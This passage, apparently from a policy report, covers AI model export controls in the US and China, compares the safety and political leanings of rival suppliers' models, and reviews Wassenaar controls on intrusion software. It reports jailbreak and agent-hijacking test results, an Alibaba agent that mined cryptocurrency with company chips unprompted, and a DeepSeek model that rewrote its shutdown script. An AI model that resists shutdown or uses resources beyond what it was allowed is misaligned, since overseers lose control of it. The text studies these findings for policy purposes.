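Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A government can order the developer to stop offering the model, but a hospital in São Paulo that has downloaded it can keep running it without any connection to the developer, and no one checks the user's nationality. Export controls on PGP failed in the 1990s for the same reason.

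Published weights also fall under the general American exemption for published material, and China's draft rules of October 2026 contain a similar exemption. A control can therefore delay the release of an open model but can do little to restrict one that has already been released.

The buyer still needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading one copy of the model takes at least 18 chips, and serving a whole ministry takes many more. Smaller open models run on a single machine but are less capable. Under the November 2026 chip rule, an Indonesian operator needs an American licence to import the chips to run its Chinese model.

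A state can avoid this by renting computing power, but it then depends on the cloud company and that company's government. For example, a ministry that runs Qwen in an American-owned data centre is protected if Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, changes its mind, but not if the US government does.

States that rely on downloaded models also depend on future releases, because a downloaded model does not improve and may be far behind what rivals offer within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who note that countries treating Chinese open weights as insurance against American pressure are exposed if Beijing changes its policy, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In October 2026 Beijing published draft controls of its own.

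### China's draft controls

Chinese officials had spent months preparing for model controls. In July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting models, including open ones. FDD (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes the options as simple licensing for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones. Reuters reported that the talks covered foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

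On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry said the controls were not aimed at any country and were partly meant to keep AI that writes and alters malicious code out of the wrong hands. A similar worry prompted the American letter.

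China's proposed export rules for models depend on data, use and size. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account connected to the state broadcaster. China would ban exports of large models trained on its "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The catalogue's criteria for large models are more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The American Diffusion Rule used the same number of training operations as its threshold for closed models. Kimi K3 already has well over 2 trillion parameters.

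The draft exempts foreigners' use of Chinese models through an app, website or programming interface, the kind of access that Washington had controlled in June. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad meets that test, though a company that uses its own foreign cloud may get an automatic licence. Open-source releases of AI technology also qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry described as approval almost on filing.

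| | American letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | One company, two models | Any exporter of a listed technology |
| Foreign use over the internet | Licence required | Outside the controls |
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required | Licence required for restricted models |
| Releasing the weights openly | Licence required | Automatic licence |
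| Published criteria | None | Yes, with some vague terms |

For a buyer, the Chinese draft is easier to plan around than the June letter. The ministries published it, invited comments until 15 November and included figures that a developer can check. They also kept plenty of discretion, because they can interpret "important data" broadly and a model can enter or leave the world's top ten when a competitor releases a new one. An American customer could sue over the June letter, but a similar suit against a Chinese ministry is much harder to imagine.

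Beijing can reverse the exemption for online access, which lets Chinese companies earn money abroad while the technology stays at home. Online access gives foreign customers the least independence. A ministry that uses DeepSeek through its website has no weights to fall back on if the service stops. Open release gives customers much more independence, and the draft requires only a filing for it. But that filing gives Beijing a record of each release and a procedure that it could make stricter.

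Companies had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, before the rules were final. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. According to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 财联社, MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some still to come. An analyst quoted in the report expected this to reassure foreign customers who had hesitated over the legal risks. Neither company replied to Reuters' requests for comment, so the claim that they registered rests on state-connected media.

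China has also offered easier terms to some buyers. Its commerce ministry promised more help with technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and expressed support for developing countries. This resembles the American practice of sorting countries by closeness, and Washington may treat a hedging state less favorably if it joins the Chinese group.

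### American measures against Chinese models

The United States has also considered restricting the Chinese models that compete with its own. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. The bill had evidently not taken effect by the summer of 2026, when, according to CEPA, Chinese models had customers in the United States and elsewhere.

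Later measures concentrated on distillation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials accused the company of training it on the outputs of American models and threatened investigations and sanctions against Chinese AI companies. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and called distillation widespread in both countries. The ministry's July talks had also covered tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models.

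On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026). The advisory recommended defences to American companies, but neither it nor the July threats prohibited anyone from downloading or using a Chinese model.

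Sanctions on Moonshot would probably have little effect on a Brazilian or Indian user who already had the weights. Adding the company to the Entity List would limit its American supplies, as it did Hikvision's, but customers abroad could keep using its models. A ban on American companies hosting Chinese models would affect third countries more, because some of their developers reach those models through American clouds and platforms such as OpenRouter. These developers would have to move to hosts outside the United States or change models, and American companies would lose the business of hosting Chinese models for foreign users.

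## How far rival AI suppliers differ in safety and values

A buyer who replaces an American AI model with a Chinese one may end up with worse, better or similar safeguards. The claim that export controls push buyers towards "less safety-conscious" suppliers therefore has to be tested by comparing suppliers on at least four things: how well a model resists misuse, how much its developer tests and discloses before release, whether its answers favour a government's version of events, and what happens to the data users enter. Few suppliers do well or badly on all four.

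### Resistance to misuse

Much of the evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American reference models. AI agents running on that model were also 12 times more likely than agents running on the American models to obey an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

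Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American AI, so it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the results cover only DeepSeek's 2025 models, not Chinese models in general.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a better comparison of safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with the protections the public gets, including classifiers, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, as a ministry might if it downloaded them.

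GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. Attacks that CAISI designed for each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but less time than against the American closed models.

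The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 on browser flaws was part of the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes also ran Moonshot's model through a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows what Kimi K3 could do to a small, poorly protected organisation.

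Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so this does not show that the American safeguards were better. The assessment compares how dangerous the models could be, and by that measure the American ones were more dangerous.

Independent benchmarks cover more suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, collected benchmark scores for eight of them in May 2026. Stanford's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the best score is 1. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard also tests honesty under pressure and resistance to hijacking, and lower scores are better.

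| Developer and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (US) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 (US) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 (US) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max (China) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 (China) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
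| DeepSeek, V4 Pro (China) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Large 3 (France) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

A supplier's nationality is a poor guide to these scores. Chinese models came first on both refusal benchmarks, and the French company Mistral came last on all three benchmarks. A Brazilian ministry that chose Mistral to avoid American and Chinese suppliers would have got the weakest safeguards measured.

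The two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, do better on the dashboard than the other suppliers. On its hijacking test, where lower scores are better, they scored 41.5 and 44.5, Google 68, Z.ai 75.8, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral about 90. Alibaba's Qwen has no result on that test, and its average leaves the test out. If Qwen had scored 90, its average would be about 62 instead of 56.3, making it worse than DeepSeek's.

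Some models with high refusal scores do worse when a test also checks whether they answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Z.ai's model led AIR-Bench but scored only 0.46 on a part of HELM Safety that does this. The Qwen model in the table is available only through Alibaba's service, so its scores are weak evidence about the smaller Qwen models that foreign developers download.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models could behave in ways that ordinary evaluations might not detect. This is a reasonable worry about any complicated model, but outsiders can at least examine the weights of an open model, which they cannot do with Claude or GPT.

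Misuse in practice depends heavily on who runs the model. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Its safeguards had failed, but the attackers were using Anthropic's own service, so the company could see the activity, ban the accounts and warn the targets. DeepSeek and Moonshot could not have done this for copies of their models running on the attackers' own computers, and neither could OpenAI for one of its open-weight models.

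### Testing and disclosure before release

The Future of Life Institute also asked seven experts, including one at a Chinese university, to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe all failed.

The gap is clearest in outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all named independent organisations that had tested their current models before release. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. xAI's documentation did not specify. Neither the three Chinese companies nor Mistral ran a public programme that paid outsiders to find ways around a model's safeguards.

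The leaders' tests had limits too. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after its staff had begun using GPT-5.5 widely, and they needed the company's approval to publish pre-release results. Google itself wrote the public summary of its testers' findings. All four American leaders had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

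The grades probably exaggerate how much the companies differ in practice. The institute relies on published documents, so it cannot always tell whether a company does little on safety or just doesn't publish what it does. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey. Chinese companies also report to their regulator, which gives them less reason to explain their practices publicly, so the institute gave its graders a summary of Chinese law.

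Chinese organisations also publish unflattering results. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that 6 percent of the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 model wrote before answering touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which reports this finding, also reports that CAICT rated two models as high-risk. Alibaba researchers disclosed that one of their AI agents had, without being told to, opened a connection to an outside computer and used company chips to mine cryptocurrency.

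Chinese policy has also moved closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists the loss of human control over AI among the risks that developers should prepare for. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that covers loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, and harmful manipulation.

The institute had criticised DeepSeek in July for having no such framework. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how the new policy sorts unreleased models into three levels. If a model is weaker than the best existing open model, DeepSeek may publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. If it matches or beats that model, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models,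 DeepSeek must also show in writing that the margin of safety is sufficient.

The levels are relative, so a careless release by another company would let DeepSeek publish a model of similar strength under easier conditions. The American companies' conditional promises to pause have the same weakness. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full safety analysis. The company does promise to test every open model without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters are not included with the weights.

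The policy was two days old on 5 December, so there is no record of how DeepSeek applies it. Z.ai has already delayed the open release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the company DeepLearning.AI. American companies have made comparable decisions. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

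### Political content

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 12 percent of cases in Chinese and 5 percent in English, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The gap in English was therefore about twofold.

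The language of the question matters even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model that CAISI tested in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Mexican school using it in Spanish would probably notice little of this, but Chinese-speaking users in Malaysia or Singapore could get a noticeably different picture of Taiwan or Xinjiang, even if an Indonesian or American company hosts the model.

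Smaller studies have found similar effects on subjects other than China. CEPA describes an Estonian report on how DeepSeek answers questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. When asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, DeepSeek replied vaguely and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". In an audit, the group Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war and found that DeepSeek's answers changed with the language used. Seven questions are enough to show that the problem exists, but too few to measure how common it is.

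CAISI scored every model on Chinese government talking points but not American ones, so its results cannot show whether American models lean towards Washington. Studies of how models answer survey questions, which don't look for any one government's positions, show that Western models also have leanings.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. The models' views differed from the general public's by about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback moved the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

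*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared an Anthropic model's answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in different countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not reliably bring its answers closer to the views of people who speak that language.

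*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's models gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A simple, partial remedy was to tell the models to answer as a person from a given country. This brought the newer models closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81 percent of the countries and territories studied. All three studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

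A model's lean towards Californian opinions on family or religion is a different kind of bias from repeating a government's denial of a massacre. The first comes mostly from the text and people used in training, while Chinese law requires AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". But a religious ministry in Indonesia may encounter the first kind far more often, because its users ask about marriage more than about Taiwan. The American government has also tried to influence content. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only models that follow its principle of "ideological neutrality", which gives companies a commercial reason to adjust their models to an administration's idea of neutrality.

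Some political behaviour does not depend on a model's country of origin. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave several models more than 400 invented international crises, based on a database of real military disputes. DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, a small version of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2 all preferred more aggressive responses than GPT-4o did. A foreign ministry that wanted cautious advice would have had to test each model.

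### What happens to users' data

In June 2026 all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, across both blocs, trained their models on consumers' conversations by default. Anthropic asked users for permission until August 2025, when it switched to letting them opt out. OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempted business customers, and Alibaba gave users no way to opt out.

The Chinese companies have a worse security record, though it consists of a few cases. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database of more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured it about half an hour after Wiz got in touch. That February South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended, and later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed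 in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

China's own rules on generative AI forbid companies to collect unnecessary personal information, and its cybersecurity centre publicly named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorised. Foreign users could benefit if Z.ai then changed the app for everyone, but they have no practical way to complain to the Chinese regulator.

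Where a model is hosted matters more for privacy than its supplier's privacy policy. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Google publish only those of weaker models and Anthropic publishes none. A tax office that runs Z.ai's GLM on its own machines sends no data to Z.ai or Beijing, but one that uses Claude through Anthropic's servers exposes its data to US demands under the Cloud Act. The open Chinese model is safer against access by a foreign supplier, provided that the tax office can secure its own computers as well as a large cloud company secures its data centres, which many tax offices cannot do.

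### Why home rules rarely travel with a model

China has some of the world's most detailed rules for public chatbots. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, companies should maintain at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000. Many of these risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would concern regulators in any country.

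China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company in Jakarta that downloads Qwen and runs it for Indonesians, or a Chinese company's service that only foreigners use. The output of a downloaded model may also lack the labels that Chinese rules have required on AI-generated content since 2025.

Part of the content training is in the weights, so it remains when someone else runs the model. This is why Kimi K2 Thinking gives Party-approved answers on an American government server. The filters that a company runs around its model do not come with the weights. A foreign buyer can therefore keep some of the political training and lose much of the protection against misuse, the reverse of what a careful buyer would want.

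Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, found in tests that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. An adopter that downloads the model gets it without those guardrails and would have to add its own.

American rules have the same limits. California and New York require the largest developers to publish information about their safety testing, which a foreign buyer can read. But a Kenyan company that downloads an OpenAI open-weight model gets the weights without OpenAI's filters, and the laws do not require it to use them. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, argues more generally that open weights expose the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls.

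AI suppliers can use licences to impose a few conditions on users abroad. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot attached a custom licence to Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. Enforcing licence conditions against a user on another continent would be slow at best, as American exporters found when they wrote restrictions into their contracts in the 1990s.

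### What adopters change

An adopter's own government often has more power over a chatbot than the supplier's government does. Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy, so a company offering a public chatbot in Thailand has reason to block certain answers whether the model comes from Google or Alibaba. In January 2026 two non-aligned states, Indonesia and Malaysia, temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's American company xAI, after xAI failed to stop users from making sexualised images of real people with it. The Future of Life Institute cites research estimating that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including about 23,000 of children.

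Open weights also let adopters change the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity gathered about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics, and reported that the retrained model had kept its reasoning ability. A government could use the same approach to make a model repeat the government's propaganda, and a criminal can remove a model's refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models.

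Adopters can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training on harmless examples made Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 more likely to answer harmful requests. A hospital that trains a model on its own medical records may therefore need to repeat the safety tests, whichever country the model came from.

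In Southeast Asia, knowing where a model was developed can reveal little about it, because local developers adapt both American and Chinese models. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for the region's languages. Its third generation was based on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The fourth has one version based on Google's Gemma 3 and another on Alibaba's Qwen3. In Indonesia, the telecom operator Indosat and the technology company GoTo built Sahabat-AI on Google and Meta models that AI Singapore had already adapted.

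Chinese companies have also built on American models. Alibaba's research academy built the first SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Meta's Llama 2, then used Alibaba's own Qwen for a later version. Singapore's Sea AI Lab built its Sailor2 model on Qwen. A ministry choosing one of these models has to ask who developed the original, who trained it last and on what data, and who filters its answers now.

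Researchers could also use SEA-LION to measure how much of a supplier's influence survives adaptation, because one team adapted both a Google model and an Alibaba model for the same region. They could ask both adapted versions the same questions about the South China Sea, religion and dangerous chemicals in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai, and compare each version's answers with those of its original. If the adapted versions resembled each other more than they resembled their originals, the adopter's training would have outweighed the supplier's. Any remaining gap between the two adapted versions would be a reasonable estimate of the influence the supplier keeps.

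### What the differences do to the displacement calculation

The displacement calculation uses q_A and q_B, the shares of the controlled supplier's and its rival's deployments that are adequately safeguarded. Both shares depend on which of the four differences counts as a safeguard. Treating a model's rate of bad answers as its share of bad deployments is crude, but it shows how much the threshold changes with that choice.

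| What counts as adequate | q_A (American) | q_B (Chinese) | Displacement rate above which a control adds bad deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses malicious requests despite a common jailbreak (2025 models) | 92% | 6% | about 9% |
| Avoids Party narratives in Chinese | 97–98% | 88% | about 17–25% |
| Avoids Party narratives in English | 97–98% | 95% | about 40–60% |
| Does not train on consumers' conversations by default | 0% | 0% | 100%, which no rate can exceed |

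The evidence supports the first difference well when leading American services are compared with downloaded Chinese models, particularly on biology questions and agent hijacking. It does not support a general difference between the two countries as well, since Qwen scored above Gemini on both refusal benchmarks and xAI did about as badly as DeepSeek on hijacking. The 2025 figures in the table probably understate the safety of newer models such as GLM-5.2.

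Outside testing is the best-documented difference between the large American companies and their rivals, including Mistral. The table omits it because it is a fact about the developer, and a well-tested model can still be badly deployed. The evidence for a difference in political content is strong in Chinese but weak in most other languages. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking on users' data. If the standard is that no foreign company sees the data, a self-hosted Chinese model passes and a hosted American one fails, so a buyer who switches from the American model to the Chinese one improves the count.

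The calculation should also use the safeguards of the buyers who actually switch to the rival, which may differ from the rival's average. In an invented example, 90 percent of the American supplier's deployments have adequate safeguards. Among buyers who download the rival's model, 80 percent of those who add their own filters and tests have adequate safeguards, compared with 30 percent of those who do not. A control then does harm once the displacement rate passes 14 percent if none of these buyers add filters and tests, 22 percent if half do, and 50 percent if all do.

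A buyer who leaves to control its own data may well have the staff to add those filters, but one who leaves because the rival is cheaper may run the model as downloaded.

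## How controls reach safety and security tools

Buyers who add their own filters and tests to a downloaded model need tools to do so, and people who defend ordinary computer networks need tools too. Governments seldom set out to restrict these tools, but they do restrict tools for breaking into computers, and the two kinds overlap so much that a control on one can also restrict the other.

### Why a defender's tool resembles an attacker's

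A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an intruder could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Defenders also write exploits. A company that finds a flaw may need one to convince the software's maker that the flaw is serious, and later to check that the repair worked. Penetration testers, whom an organisation pays to break into its own network, also need software that delivers exploits and then controls the machines they have entered. Unlike intruders, they have the owner's permission, but this cannot be determined from the code.

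Programs that never break into anything can use the same methods as intruders. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) give two examples in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts a running program and changes what it does next so that engineers can repair or monitor software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering how the operating system ran.

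### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the main precedent to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western spyware against dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. People involved in the talks told Just Security that they wanted to stop products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police, not the exploits that researchers share.

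The drafters defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program to carry out outside instructions. The entry controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology (technical know-how) for developing it. It left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples.

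Under this wording, a German researcher could email an exploit to a Brazilian colleague without a licence, but might need one to send a program that generates similar exploits or unpublished instructions for writing them. Bratus and colleagues argued that researchers now communicate mainly by exchanging those programs and instructions. They proposed instead controlling "exfiltration software", which sends people's data elsewhere without their permission. That rule would not have covered Detours and BlackICE, but it might also have missed a tool that plants false files on a dissident's computer and sends nothing back.

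### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export controlled items, including penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities, to any destination except Canada. BIS could ask applicants for source code. It would presume denial for anything that had or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, even though testers need that ability when looking for such flaws.

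The proposal promised favourable review of exports to most subsidiaries of American companies and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Officials would have reviewed exports to a Brazilian or Indonesian ministry case by case, taking human rights into account.

Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company would need thousands of licences, "maybe even tens of thousands". Its engineers discuss flaws across borders by email, in bug-tracking systems and sometimes in person, and any of those conversations might count as an export. Google had also paid outside researchers, including some in Brazil, more than $4 million for reporting flaws. Martin and Willis argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it.

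BIS received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. Human-rights and internet-freedom groups, which the control was meant to satisfy, had joined the security industry in opposing it.

In autumn 2015, HP's withdrawal from the Japanese edition of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, gave the objections some support. HP's Zero Day Initiative had sponsored the contest, bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed them to the software makers. An HP manager told Threatpost that the company saw no quick way to get licences while the contest was running. HP reportedly spent over a million dollars on legal advice, a figure that the organiser defended and HP would not confirm.

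Japan's version of the 2013 entry was the obstacle, since the American proposal had already been abandoned. HP had sponsored the contest in Canada that spring and found the Canadian rules much clearer than Japan's, although both countries were applying the same international text. The contest in Japan went ahead without HP. The case shows that a control can drive away a company that gets flaws fixed, but it doesn't show how much research the entry prevented worldwide.

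### The exemptions of 2017

The United States tried to remove the intrusion-software controls in 2016, but the other 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would not accept even narrower wording. In December 2017 the members agreed to limit the entry to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operates or communicates with it, and to exempt programs that only install authorised updates. The control on know-how no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to people who can fix it, or analysing it with them) or to "cyber incident response" (exchanging information needed to deal with an attack).

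Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that without the exemptions, paperwork could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, by days or weeks.

Hinck pointed out that the broad definition of intrusion software remained and that it was unclear how the exemptions applied to particular products. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) also stressed the ambiguity of the definitions and compared the dispute with earlier ones over export controls. The control also had a poor record against spyware. The European Union had applied it since 2015, but reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern rulers continued.

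### Who needs a licence under the 2021 American rule

BIS put the entry into American law in October 2021, and the rule took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay (Mohawk Global, 2022). Its stated purpose was to ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), a law firm's summary. The rule controls the tools, but its Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception lets exporters send them to most destinations without applying for a licence.

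Whether the exception applies depends on who receives the tool. In the examples below, an American company sends a controlled penetration-testing program for use on the recipient's own network.

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank in Brazil | No | The exception covers Brazil |
| Private company in Egypt | No | Only Egypt's government faces a restriction |
| Ministry in Egypt | Yes | The exception excludes governments in listed countries |
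| Private hospital in China | No | Hospitals, banks and insurers get favourable treatment |
| Software company in China | Usually | Exempt only for reporting flaws or responding to attacks |

The Egyptian ministry gets the worst terms for a defender in a non-aligned state. The American company needs a licence to send it the tool even during an attack, because the exemption for attack response does not cover the ministry. The company may still send it the technical details of the flaw without a licence, because the exemption on know-how applies to every kind of recipient.

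In the Federal Register (2021), BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, costing exporters $2,520 in paperwork. Among shipments in the new categories, it expected 1,010 to qualify for the exception and 50 to need a licence. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception highly fact-specific and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. Both could be partly right, because BIS counted only the time spent filling in forms, not the legal fees a small security company might have to pay to find out whether it needs a licence.

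The exception also covers most foreign staff. A Vietnamese engineer at a private American security company can work with controlled tools without a licence, although nationals of a few embargoed countries cannot. The usual exemption for published material applies too, so people can still download a free penetration-testing program from an open website without a licence.

### Project Glasswing and who got in

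In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's named launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were all based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. They included a few Indian organisations, which Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes as undisclosed.

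Anthropic chose its partners for the importance of their software, and no government had required it to make this selection. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. The company also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 did, the roughly 200 partners would be 0.1 percent of them.

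Countries that are not partners also benefit. If the Linux Foundation or Microsoft repairs a flaw, a hospital in Nairobi that runs their software can install the same fix. But nobody in the programme is likely to check the billing system a local contractor wrote for that hospital. Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so organisations that install updates late may become easier targets.

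### What the June directive took from foreign defenders

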